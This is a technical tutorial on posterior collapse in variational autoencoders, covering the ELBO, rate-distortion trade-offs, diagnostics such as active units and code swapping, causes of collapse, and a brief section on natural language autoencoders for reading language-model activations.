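# Posterior collapse and text bottlenecks: getting a strong decoder to use its code

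## Autoencoders, codes and what it means for a decoder to ignore one

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learn together to copy data through a code. The encoder turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into the code, which is usually a vector much smaller than the input. The decoder rebuilds the input from the code. People train autoencoders because the code is useful. If a decoder can rebuild a sentence from forty numbers, those numbers must contain most of what distinguishes that sentence from others, so one can compare sentences by their codes or change a code to get a different sentence.

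That argument assumes that the decoder needs the code, but a decoder that is good enough at predicting text from earlier text can score well with an empty one. Training often ends with an encoder that puts nothing into the code and a decoder that ignores it. Researchers call this posterior collapse in variational autoencoders, where they have studied it most.

### The variational autoencoder and its objective

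In a plain autoencoder, the code is a fixed function of the input, and training does not constrain what the decoder produces from points between the codes of real inputs. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) decoded points on the line between the codes of two sentences, one about buying groceries and one about horses. One of the outputs was "horses are to buy any animal". A plain autoencoder also has no distribution over codes, so there is no principled way to sample one and generate a new sentence.

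*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which avoids both problems by making the code random. Write $x$ for the data and $z$ for the code. The prior $p(z)$ is the distribution of codes before looking at the data, typically a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The decoder $p(x|z)$ assigns a probability to every possible output, given a code. The encoder $q(z|x)$ gives a distribution over codes for each input, usually a Gaussian whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ the network computes from $x$. The VAE generates new data by drawing a code from the prior and passing it to the decoder.

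Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-likelihood that the whole model gives to the data. That requires an integral over all possible codes, which is out of reach for a neural decoder. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives the substitute from an identity that holds for any encoder:

$$\log p(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

Here $p(z|x)$ is the true posterior, the distribution over codes that Bayes' rule implies for the decoder as it stands. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The ELBO (evidence lower bound) can therefore never exceed the log-likelihood, and the gap between them is exactly the encoder's error. A little algebra puts the ELBO into the form that people actually train with:

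$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term, reconstruction, is the average log-probability the decoder gives $x$ over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution for $x$. The second, called the KL term or rate, measures how far that distribution is from the prior. For Gaussians it has a closed form, $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2-1)$ for each dimension. A dimension with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ adds nothing to the KL term, but it carries no information about $x$ because its value is just noise from the prior. A dimension with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$ adds about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which improves the objective only if the dimension raises the reconstruction term by more than that.

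The KL term, averaged over the data, is an upper bound on the mutual information between the input $x$ and the code $z$. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, use a standard decomposition that shows this: the average equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the encoder's overall distribution of codes from the prior. The average can greatly exceed the mutual information. If an encoder gave every input the same distribution, and that distribution differed from the prior, the KL term would be positive even though the code contained no information about the input.

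### Decoders with and without a history

The example decoder of Kingma and Welling for binary images predicts every pixel from the code alone:

$$\log p(x|z) = \sum_i \log p(x_i|z)$$

Once $z$ is fixed, the pixels are independent of each other. If the left half of a digit should match the right half, $z$ has to carry whatever makes them match. An autoregressive decoder predicts each element from the elements before it as well:

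$$\log p(x|z) = \sum_i \log p(x_i|x_{<i}, z)$$

This is the usual design for text. At each step the network receives $z$ and the preceding words, which during training are the real ones rather than the decoder's own predictions.

Take the sentence "She poured the tea into the cup", and suppose the code is empty. A decoder that predicts each word from the code alone has to use the same word probabilities for the seventh position of every sentence, and "cup" is very unlikely there. Only a code that carries something about tea and pouring can improve the guess. An autoregressive decoder also conditions on "She poured the tea into the", so it can give "cup" a high probability without a code. A code might help with the opening words, which have little or no history, but the KL term penalizes the information it carries. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman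 and Rush, 2018) points out that a large enough recurrent network can in principle model text perfectly without $z$, because the chain rule of probability, $p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i|x_{<i})$, holds for any distribution over sentences. The chain rule therefore doesn't require the hoped-for division of labour, in which $z$ holds the topic and the network handles grammar.

Bowman and colleagues measured how much a code helps each kind of decoder on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English newspaper text. When the decoder had no access to previous words, the test negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 135 without a code and 125 with one, including a KL term of 15. When it had access to previous words, the model without a code scored 100 and the VAE scored 101, including a KL term of 2. The VAE figures are upper bounds, so the true values may be somewhat lower. However, the team searched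 only among VAEs with a non-trivial KL term, and in most of its straightforward training runs that term went to zero.

### Full and partial collapse

He and colleagues define posterior collapse as a solution in which, for every input $x$,

$$q(z|x) = p(z|x) = p(z)$$

That line contains two conditions. The first, $q(z|x)=p(z)$, means that the encoder has collapsed and produces the same noise whatever the input. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) prove in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* that the second, $p(z|x)=p(z)$, holds exactly when $p(x|z)$ is the same for every value of $z$, which means that the decoder ignores the code. This follows from Bayes' rule, because $p(z|x)$ is proportional to $p(z)\,p(x|z)$ and so equals the prior if and only if the second factor does not vary with $z$. For an autoregressive decoder, the condition becomes $p(x_i|x_{<i},z)=p(x_i|x_{<i})$,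 which describes an ordinary language model.

The encoder can collapse while the decoder still depends on $z$. He et al. trained a VAE with a one-dimensional code on synthetic sequences and tracked the true posterior and the encoder's distribution. Partway through training, the true posterior had moved away from the prior for some inputs, but the encoder's distribution had not. The decoder had begun to depend on $z$ while the encoder's samples were still noise. By the end of training, both distributions had collapsed. Wang et al. note a more lasting version, in which the encoder's family of distributions is too restricted to follow a posterior that has not collapsed. The reverse case, in which the decoder ignores $z$ but the encoder has not collapsed, is unstable under the ELBO. The encoder can no longer affect reconstruction, so it can improve the objective only by bringing the KL term to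 zero.

Miladinović, Shridhar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Learning to Drop Out* that "collapse" can mislead because it sounds like a distribution shrinking to a point, when the posterior actually spreads out until it matches the prior. They suggest "posterior dispersion" as a clearer term. Older papers also call it "KL vanishing", "latent variable collapse" or "over-pruning".

Trained models seldom satisfy the equalities exactly, so several definitions add a tolerance. Song, Kim and Lee (2025) compare them in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*. The most usable one counts a model as collapsed if the KL term is below some $\epsilon$ for at least a fraction $1-\Delta$ of inputs. Song and colleagues object that a single $\epsilon$ suits no real dataset, because some inputs need almost no information to be reconstructed well and others need a lot, so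 they let the tolerance depend on the input. Their objection is sound, but they don't specify the tolerance function, so their definition is more useful in proofs than as a test to run on a model.

In partial collapse, only some of the code's dimensions carry no information about the input. Dai, Wang and Wipf, in *The Usual Suspects?* (2019), write the condition for a single dimension $j$ as $q(z_j|x)=p(z_j)$. Collapse is full when this holds for every $j$. In linear models, one can work out which dimensions collapse first. According to *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022), each direction of variation has a strength (an eigenvalue), and it drops out of the code once the weight on the KL term times the decoder's noise variance reaches that strength. Weak directions therefore drop out before strong ones, and collapse is complete when the strongest drops out.

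Partial collapse is common even with image decoders. For a plain VAE on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Song and colleagues report that only 13% of the dimensions were active. The average KL term was still 7.1 nats, so the code was working even though most of its dimensions were idle. One version of their own method raised the active share to 95%, but the estimated mutual information only went from 3.84 to 3.86. That estimate stays close to 3.9 for every model in the comparison, including one with a KL term of 67, so it seems to reflect the estimator's ceiling more than the codes themselves. Spare dimensions may well be harmless if the code is larger than the data require, but these results can't establish that.

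### What a collapsed model loses

If every input has the same distribution over codes, the code no longer represents the input, so it cannot help to compare, classify or summarise inputs. Changing $z$ also no longer changes the output, so $z$ cannot control it or produce the smooth movement between two sentences that Bowman and colleagues wanted from a VAE.

Song and colleagues add that collapse makes samples less diverse. How serious this is depends on the decoder. If an image decoder predicts each pixel from the code alone, all the coordinated variety comes from $z$, so samples from a fully collapsed model differ only by independent pixel noise. An autoregressive decoder that ignores $z$ still produces varied sentences because it draws each word at random, but it loses the variety that comes from the code. When the decoder always picks the most probable next word, a collapsed model produces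 the same sentence every time, whereas a VAE with a working code produces different sentences for different draws of $z$.

A model can ignore its code without any loss of likelihood. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters and a model whose code takes one of two values. In one solution, each value represents one cluster. In another, both values represent the entire dataset, and the rest of the model is flexible enough to reproduce the two clusters anyway. Both solutions reach the same maximum likelihood, but only the first has a useful code.

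Results on real text look similar. Miladinović and colleagues list seven sequence VAEs on the Penn Treebank. One has a KL term of 0.00 and a negative ELBO of 101.2, which is better than five of the six models that use their codes. Those five range from 101.4 to 104.5, and only the paper's own method does better, at 99.7 with a KL term of 5.1. The figures come from different papers with different architectures, so small gaps mean little. The comparison also slightly favours collapsed models. When the encoder and the true posterior both equal the prior, the ELBO is the exact log-likelihood, whereas a model with a working code usually has an ELBO somewhat below its log-likelihood. Even so, the ELBO alone would not identify the collapsed model in that list. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the reconstruction and KL terms separately, because models with equal ELBOs can divide the total between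 them differently.

### Activations, and text as a code

The autoencoders described so far encode images or sentences as vectors, whereas a natural language autoencoder encodes vectors as English.

The vectors come from inside a language model, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model produces a long vector of numbers called an activation, which later layers use to compute what comes next. An activation can therefore contain information that never appears in the model's output, such as a rhyme the model has already chosen or a sign that it is being tested. People can't read this information directly from the numbers. Sparse autoencoders, an established tool for interpreting activations, break each one down into a weighted sum of entries from a fixed dictionary, but someone still has to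 work out what each entry means. A description in plain English would avoid that step and wouldn't be limited to a fixed set of concepts, which is attractive to anyone who has to audit a model before release.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built autoencoders of this kind at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One language model, the verbalizer, writes a text about an activation, and a second, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from that text alone (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). Slava Chalnev arrived at the same idea independently (*How robust are natural language autoencoders*).

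The reconstructor has no earlier elements of the activation to rely on, so it can't ignore its code as easily as the decoder in a text VAE can. If it ignored the text, it could do no better than guess the average activation every time, which would explain none of the variance. The reconstructors of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain 60 to 80% of it, so they clearly use the text. But a reconstructor can still ignore some of the claims in a text, much as a decoder can ignore some dimensions of a vector. The text can also be useful without being readable or related in meaning to the activation, because the reconstruction objective requires neither.

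Most remedies for posterior collapse either relax the KL term, by phasing it in slowly or applying it only above a threshold, or hide part of what the decoder sees besides the code. The decoder in a natural language autoencoder has no earlier tokens to hide, and the KL penalty in training keeps the text readable. It is unclear whether remedies designed for vector codes still help when the code is English.

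## Measuring whether a decoder uses its code

The ELBO can rank a collapsed model above one with a working code, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a plain language model costs 100 nats a sentence, meaning that its average negative log-likelihood on test sentences is 100. Two VAEs have the same decoder, plus a code:

| Invented example | Reconstruction loss | KL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
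| Plain language model | 100 | none | 100 |
| Model A | 99.9 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Model B | 92 | 9 | 101 |

The total is the negative ELBO, so lower is better, and A beats B by one nat. But A's code carries at most 0.1 nats and improves the reconstruction by 0.1 nats, so A is in effect the plain language model with an unused encoder. B's code improves the reconstruction by 8 nats, but its KL term adds 9 nats to the total. Choosing the model with the lowest total therefore selects A, even though comparing sentences by their codes requires B.

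### Rate and distortion

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, treat the two parts of the total as separate axes. The rate $R$ is the average KL term, and the distortion $D$ is the average reconstruction loss:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big], \qquad D = -\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]$$

The negative ELBO is $D+R$, so when $D$ is plotted against $R$, all models with the same ELBO lie on one diagonal line. A model with $R=0$ and $D=100$ has the same ELBO as one with $R=40$ and $D=60$, but the first model's code carries no information about the input, while the second's may be very informative.

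The mutual information $I$ between input and code limits where a model can lie:

$$H - D \le I \le R$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the data, the average number of nats per input that a perfect model would need. The right-hand inequality is the usual upper bound from the KL term. The left-hand one holds because even the best possible decoder can't reduce distortion below $H-I$, the uncertainty about the input that remains once the code is known. Together they give $D+R\ge H$. A flexible enough model can reach equality at any rate from 0 to $H$, and the ELBO is the same at all of those points. Real networks can't reach the whole line. For them, the ELBO optimum is the point where one more nat of rate reduces distortion by exactly one nat, and Alemi and colleagues note that its position depends sensitively on the architecture.

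If the plain language model in the example were perfect, $H$ would be 100 and B's code would carry between 8 and 9 nats. In practice nobody knows $H$, and the language model's loss is only an upper bound on it. If $H$ were 95, the lower bound on what B's code carries would be only 3 nats.

Alemi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a toy dataset, which they generated from a hidden binary variable with added noise, so that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the variable. A very flexible VAE trained on the ELBO matched the data distribution with a rate of 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to minimise distortion at a rate of 0.5 nats, it matched the data just as well, and its codes formed two clusters corresponding to the two values of the hidden variable. Dozens of random initialisations gave essentially the same results.

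They also trained a VAE with an autoregressive decoder on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with different weights on the KL term. A weight of 1.1 gave a rate of 0.0004 and a distortion of 80.6, while a weight of 1 gave a rate of 6.2 and a distortion of 74.1. The sums of rate and distortion are almost equal, at 80.6 and 80.3, but the first model reconstructed an 8 as a 3, while the second kept the digit's identity and stroke width and varied the details. Across 209 training runs with 12 architectures, the best sum, 80.2, came from a model with a rate of zero.

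### The KL term and its two parts

The average KL term is the first number to check because training already computes it. A value near zero shows that the code is almost empty. A large value is much weaker evidence that the code carries information, since an encoder that ignores its input can produce one too. For example, a hypothetical model C could give every input $\mu=3$ and $\sigma=1$ in two dimensions and the prior in the others. Its KL term would be 9, the same as B's.

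The KL term is also poor evidence that a decoder uses its code if the training method fixes the term's value. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, trained text VAEs with free bits, a method that penalizes the KL term only above a set threshold. The KL terms ended up very close to whatever threshold they chose.

The second check therefore estimates the two parts of the average KL term separately, the mutual information and the mismatch with the prior:

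$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The average posterior $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. For model C, the mutual information is 0 and the mismatch is 9. For model B, the mutual information would be 8 and the mismatch 1 if the plain language model and B's decoder were both perfect. We can estimate the mismatch by encoding an input, sampling a code $z$, and computing $\log q(z)-\log p(z)$, with $q(z)$ approximated by the average of $q(z|x')$ over a batch of inputs $x'$. This takes little compute because it needs no decoder passes.

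He et al. tracked both parts on Yelp reviews while gradually raising the weight on the KL term. The KL term increased early in training, but the mutual information stayed small, and the model eventually collapsed. Someone watching only the KL term would have thought for a while that the decoder was using the code.

The weakness of the mutual information estimate is that it has an upper limit. Hoffman and Johnson (2016) point out in *ELBO Surgery* that, for a dataset of $N$ inputs, the code can at most identify which input it came from, so the mutual information cannot exceed $\log N$. That is 11.5 nats for 100,000 sentences, but an estimate from a small batch has a much lower limit. If the estimator compares each code with 50 inputs including its own, it can return little more than $\log 50$, about 3.9. He and colleagues report estimates of 3.89, 3.91 and 3.93 for three sets of image models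 with KL terms of 70, 45 and 25. A batch of about 50 would explain these figures, and also those of Song and colleagues, which stay near 3.9 on photographs of faces even at a KL term of 459. An estimate close to the logarithm of the batch size therefore can't show how much more information the code carries, or how much of the KL term is mismatch.

### Active units

The next check looks at each dimension of the code separately. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015), measure how much the encoder's mean for dimension $j$ varies from input to input:

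$$A_j = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[z_j]\big)$$

They call a dimension, or unit, active if $A_j$ exceeds 0.01. They chose that threshold partly because the values of $A_j$ fell into two widely separated groups in every model they examined. Other models may not have such a clear gap, so it's worth plotting the values before counting active units. The check takes one pass of the encoder over the test set.

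The number of active units doesn't measure how much information the dimensions carry. A dimension with $A_j=0.01$ and noise of variance 1 for every input is at the threshold, but it can carry at most $\tfrac12\log(1.01)$, or about 0.005 nats. On Yelp, He and colleagues gave the KL term a weight of 0.6 and got an average of 3.8 active units with an estimated mutual information of only 0.1 nats. The count can also miss a dimension if the encoder changes its variance from input to input but not its mean.

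He et al. report all these measurements for questions and answers from Yahoo. Their method, aggressive encoder training, updates the encoder many times for each decoder update early in training. The figures are averages over five runs, and the likelihoods are in nats per text.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | KL term | Mutual information | Active units (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a code | 328.0 | – | – | – |
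| Plain VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VAE, KL weight 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 20.4 |
| VAE, KL weight 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| VAE, KL weight 0.6 | 328.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Aggressive encoder training | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| The same with KL annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 15.0 |

Adding annealing to aggressive training almost doubled the number of active units but hardly changed the KL term or the mutual information, so the same information was probably spread over more dimensions. Bosc and Vincent know of no theoretical or empirical evidence that one should maximise the number of active units. They add that some versions of free bits maximise it trivially, by giving each dimension its own KL allowance.

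A related mistake is to judge the code by training a classifier on the encoder's means. Bosc and Vincent did this with a Yelp model whose KL term was 0.0002. From the means, the classifier predicted whether a review was positive or negative with an F1 score of 81.5 (F1 combines precision and recall). From sampled codes it scored 49.6, which is chance. The encoder had kept traces of an earlier training phase in tiny differences between the means. A classifier can magnify those differences because the means contain no noise, but the decoder receives samples, where noise hides them. The active-unit threshold would have caught this case, since a KL term of 0.0002 limits every $A_j$ to 0.0004. Still, anyone using a classifier to learn what reaches the decoder should use sampled codes.

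### Comparison with a decoder that has no code

Bowman and colleagues observed that a collapsed text VAE is effectively an ordinary language model, so the natural baseline is the same decoder trained on the same data without a code. This check takes the most compute because it requires a second training run.

For a fair comparison of likelihoods, one should also tighten the VAE's bound. He and colleagues did this by averaging over $K=500$ codes for each input:

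$$\log p(x) \approx \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x|z_k)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k|x)}, \qquad z_k \sim q(z|x)$$

With $K=1$, this equals the ELBO on average. More samples bring it closer to the true log-likelihood, but each sample requires one decoder pass.

A likelihood close to the baseline is weak evidence about whether the decoder uses its code. On Yahoo, the collapsed VAE is one nat worse than the plain language model, and the model with aggressive training is 0.2 nats worse even though its KL term is 5.6. A clear improvement over the baseline, such as the 1.3 nats for aggressive training with annealing, is good evidence that the code helps. A model can also use its code and still describe the data worse than it would without one, as the 4.2-nat deficit at a KL weight of 0.2 shows.

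The reconstruction loss is easier to interpret when it alone is compared with the baseline. In the invented example, it is 99.9 for A and 92 for B, compared with 100 for the plain language model. But it has to be read alongside the rate, because a model can reconstruct its input very well by copying it into the code. At a KL weight of 0.1, the MNIST model of Alemi and colleagues had a distortion of just 4.8, but its rate was 156 and its total was twice that of the collapsed model. New images sampled from it were very poor.

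### Swapping codes between inputs

The most direct test is to give the decoder the wrong code. One encodes an unrelated input $x'$, passes its code to the decoder, and measures the loss on $x$:

$$D_{\text{swap}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x')}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]$$

In practice, this means shuffling the codes within a test batch and rerunning the decoder. If the decoder ignores the code, $D_{\text{swap}}$ equals $D$. In the invented example, A's loss might go from 99.9 to 100 and B's from 92 to 104.

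B does worse with the wrong code than the plain language model does with none, because its decoder relies on the code and a wrong one misleads it. The rise of 12 nats therefore overstates what the code contains. For a perfect decoder,

$$D_{\text{swap}} - D = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}}(x)\,q(z)\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\,q(z|x)\big)$$

The second term is large when a wrong code makes the decoder confident in the wrong output. Even a code that stores only the first word of a sentence can produce a big rise, because the decoder gives the real first word a tiny probability when the code is wrong. The test is good at showing that a decoder uses its code, but the size of the rise is hard to interpret.

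If the loss doesn't rise, the encoder may have collapsed while the decoder still depends on the code. To test the decoder alone, one can draw several codes from the prior and compare $\log p(x|z)$ for a fixed $x$. Any variation means the decoder responds to the code. The average loss under codes from the prior can rise just because the average posterior is far from the prior, so that the decoder receives codes unlike those it was trained on.

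A quick check can be done without computing a loss. Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019), in *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models*, drew different codes from the prior and had the decoder choose the most probable word at each step. A text VAE trained without any remedy for collapse produced the same sentence every time, about a company that expected to report net income. When the decoder sampled each word instead, the sentences looked reasonable and would not have revealed the collapse.

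With a natural language autoencoder, one can also change a single claim in the text and leave the rest of the code alone.

### A code in use can still be of little use

A model can pass all these checks and still have an undesirable code. Bosc and Vincent studied what text VAEs store when training forces them to store something. They used four datasets of news, product reviews, questions and business reviews, with about 100,000 training texts each, and set the minimum KL term to 2 or 8 nats. They compared the loss at each word position with that of a same-sized language model without a code.

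The improvement was concentrated in the first couple of words and near the end of the sentence, where the loss with 8 nats was around 50% lower than the language model's. The improvement was much smaller in the middle, and on Yelp with 2 nats the VAEs were worse than the language model between positions 6 and 13. The gain near the end reflects sentence length. In the Yelp data, the second-to-last token is a punctuation mark that always precedes the end, so predicting its position means predicting the length.

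Bosc and Vincent conclude that most of the gain at a position comes from information about the word in that position. The decoder sees the real preceding words, so information about the first word cannot help it predict the second. Information about later words can help it predict earlier ones, but less so as the distance grows.

They also checked how often a reconstruction had the same first word, and exactly the same length, as the original. They compared the results with those of a hypothetical code that held only the text's topic or sentiment label, and a decoder that always guessed the most common first word and length for that label. The VAEs had 16-dimensional codes and a minimum of 8 nats.

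| Dataset | First word, VAE | First word, label only | Length, VAE | Length, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 29.6% | 12.9% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Amazon | 42.4% | 14.0% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Yahoo | 56.6% | 11.3% | 17.1% | 4.9% |
| Yelp | 53.0% | 14.1% | 33.7% | 9.7% |

The first-word effect appears in all four datasets, but the length effect is absent for the longer AGNews texts. In one hand-picked example, the code preserved the opening of a sentence but lost the event it described. The original was about Michael Owen heading England's winning goal, and the reconstruction was about him missing the rest of the season with a knee injury.

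This is a poor use of 8 nats, because an ordinary language model can already continue any opening a user types, and one can control length by stopping early. Whether it also hurts classification depends on the data. A classifier given only the first three words reached 81% of the full-text score on AGNews, where openings often name a country, company or team. On Yahoo it reached 30%, because many questions start with the same few words whatever their topic. Most of the KL terms that Bosc and Vincent collected from earlier text VAEs were between 2 and 6 nats, so those codes may have had the same problem.

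A different training procedure put better content into a code of about the same size, so the amount of information wasn't the obstacle. Bosc and Vincent first trained the encoder with a decoder that used one word distribution for every position and received no previous words. They then froze the encoder and trained a normal recurrent decoder on its codes. On Amazon reviews, with the same encoder design and the same 8-nat minimum, reconstructions reproduced the original's first word 22% of the time instead of 42%. Sentiment agreement between originals and reconstructions rose from 30.8 to 34.1 (F1), and perplexity, a per-word measure of prediction error, increased only from 44.4 to 45.4.

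Bosc and Vincent suspect that the left-to-right decoder biases the code towards the first words of the text. The decoder's loss is highest on those words early in training, so they may dominate the encoder's training signal. Bosc and Vincent did not test this directly, but it fits the improvement they got from a decoder that ignores word order.

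## Finding out why the code is dropped

An unused code can have several causes, and a fix for one may not help with another. For instance, if the decoder's noise variance is too high, an empty code is optimal under the training objective, so training the encoder more will not help. Researchers disagree about whether collapse usually comes from the objective or from the way training optimizes it.

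### A decoder that can do without the code

*Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) argues that a VAE with a strong decoder should drop its code even if training works perfectly. The argument treats the VAE as a way to send data in as few nats as possible.

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the trained model. To transmit an input $x$, the sender draws a code $z$ from $q(z|x)$, sends it using the prior, and then sends whatever the code leaves open about $x$. The average message length is

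$$C_{\text{naive}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(z) - \log p(x|z)\big]$$

This is longer than necessary because the sender was free to pick any code that $q(z|x)$ makes likely. The sender can let a second message determine the pick. The receiver decodes $z$, then $x$, then runs the encoder on $x$ to obtain $q(z|x)$, and reads the second message from which code the sender picked. That message is worth $-\log q(z|x)$ nats on average, so we subtract it:

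$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z|x) - \log p(z) - \log p(x|z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[-\mathrm{ELBO}(x)\big]$$

This scheme is called bits-back coding. As an invented example, suppose the code has eight values that are equally likely under the prior, and the encoder splits its probability evenly between two of them. Sending the code takes $\log 8$, or 2.08 nats, and the receiver recovers $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the choice between the two values. The difference, 1.39 nats, is the KL term for that input.

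The identity between the ELBO and the log-likelihood then gives a lower limit on the message length, where $H$ is again the entropy of the data:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x))\big] \;\ge\; H + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x))\big]$$

The last term is the extra message length caused by an inaccurate encoder. If the true posterior in the example gave the two values probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the encoder's even split would add 0.51 nats.

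Suppose the decoder can match the data distribution without the code. If it ignores $z$, the true posterior equals the prior, which the encoder can reproduce exactly, and the total is $H$. A solution that uses the code also takes at least $H$ nats, plus the encoder's error. Real encoders almost never match a complicated posterior exactly, so the collapsed solution has the higher ELBO. With a perfect encoder, the two solutions would have the same ELBO, which is why Alemi and colleagues found a line of models with equal ELBOs.

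Chen and colleagues call the result information preference, meaning that the code holds only what the decoder can't model from its own context. This also affects decoders that don't see earlier pixels, because the code doesn't help predict a pixel that is independent of all the others, although such pixels are rare in images. Chen and colleagues use the effect by limiting which earlier pixels the decoder sees, so that the code has to carry the rest of the information.

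The argument assumes a decoder that needs no help from the code, and real decoders fall short of that. On Yahoo, aggressive encoder training with annealing beat the plain language model by 1.3 nats, so a code could still improve the model. This doesn't refute Chen et al., because the 500-sample likelihood estimate removes most of the encoder's error, and their argument depends on that error. They also describe information preference as an "asymptotic view" that holds only when training optimizes the ELBO well, and they used KL annealing and free bits in their own experiments.

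One can check for this cause by taking a model that already uses its code, perhaps one trained with a low KL weight, and continuing to train it on the ordinary ELBO. If the KL term falls to zero while the ELBO keeps improving, the objective itself is higher with an empty code. If a more flexible encoder distribution stops the fall, the encoder's error was probably the reason that using the code lowered the ELBO.

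### An encoder that trails the decoder

He et al. look for the cause in the first few epochs of training. The ELBO equals the log-likelihood minus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. The encoder affects only the divergence, so it can improve the ELBO only by matching the true posterior. The decoder affects both terms. Using $z$ can raise the likelihood, but it also moves the true posterior away from the encoder's distribution, which is almost the same for every input at the start of training. If the encoder does not adapt quickly enough, the decoder can improve the ELBO by ignoring $z$ again. The true posterior then equals the prior, so the encoder learns to match the prior, and gradient steps no longer lead out of the collapsed state, even when a better solution exists.

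In He et al.'s synthetic experiment, the true posterior moved away from the prior but the encoder's approximate posterior did not, and both ended up collapsed. The data were 20,000 sequences of ten tokens, generated by a recurrent network whose code came from four Gaussian clusters. Because the VAE's code had only one dimension, they could compute the mean of the true posterior by summing over a fine grid. They plotted this mean against the encoder's mean for 500 validation sequences. An accurate encoder would put the points on the diagonal, but ordinary training left them all at the origin.

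Aggressive encoder training addresses this lag. Before each decoder update, the encoder trains on random batches until the ELBO stops improving, which usually takes 30 to 100 encoder updates. He et al. estimate the mutual information on validation data after every epoch. Once it stops rising, usually within five epochs, they switch to ordinary training for the rest of the run. On the synthetic data, the points ended up roughly along the diagonal.

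They also varied the number of inner updates on Yelp. The plain VAE's figures are averages over five runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Encoder updates per decoder update | Negative log-likelihood | KL term | Mutual information | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 358.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 357.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| 30 | 357.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| 50 | 356.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 29.6 |
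| 70 | 357.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 24.2 |
| Until the ELBO stops improving | 357.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 21.4 |

Ten updates recovered less than half of the information, and using more than 30 made little difference. On Yelp, training took 3.7 times as long as for a plain VAE. It took 2.2 times as long on Yahoo and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters.

This is good evidence that lag can cause collapse. The architecture and the objective were the same as for the plain VAE, and the code stayed in use after ordinary training resumed, so collapse was avoidable. But other results suggest that lag doesn't fully explain collapse. Semi-amortized training, which refines the encoder's distribution separately for each input, should also reduce lag. Yet when He et al. ran it with 10 refinement steps and no annealing, its KL term was only 0.1 on Yahoo and 0.3 on Yelp. Wang and colleagues tested aggressive encoder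 training on subsampled versions of the two datasets and got a mutual information of 0.4 and 0.1, compared with He et al.'s 3.0 and 2.4. The different data and settings may explain the gap, but anyone using the method should check that it worked.

When the encoder lags behind the decoder, the decoder's $\log p(x|z)$ at early checkpoints already varies between codes drawn from the prior, while the mutual information under the encoder is still close to zero. One can then freeze the decoder at that checkpoint and train only the encoder. If both the ELBO and the mutual information rise, the encoder was lagging.

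### Decoder noise that exceeds the variation in the data

A code can also collapse when the encoder matches the true posterior exactly. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, using a model simple enough to solve. The decoder is linear with Gaussian noise,

$$p(x|z) = \mathcal{N}(Wz + m,\; vI),$$

where $v$ is the noise variance. With a standard Gaussian prior, this is probabilistic PCA, a probabilistic version of principal component analysis. The eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the data's covariance matrix give the variance of the data along each principal direction.

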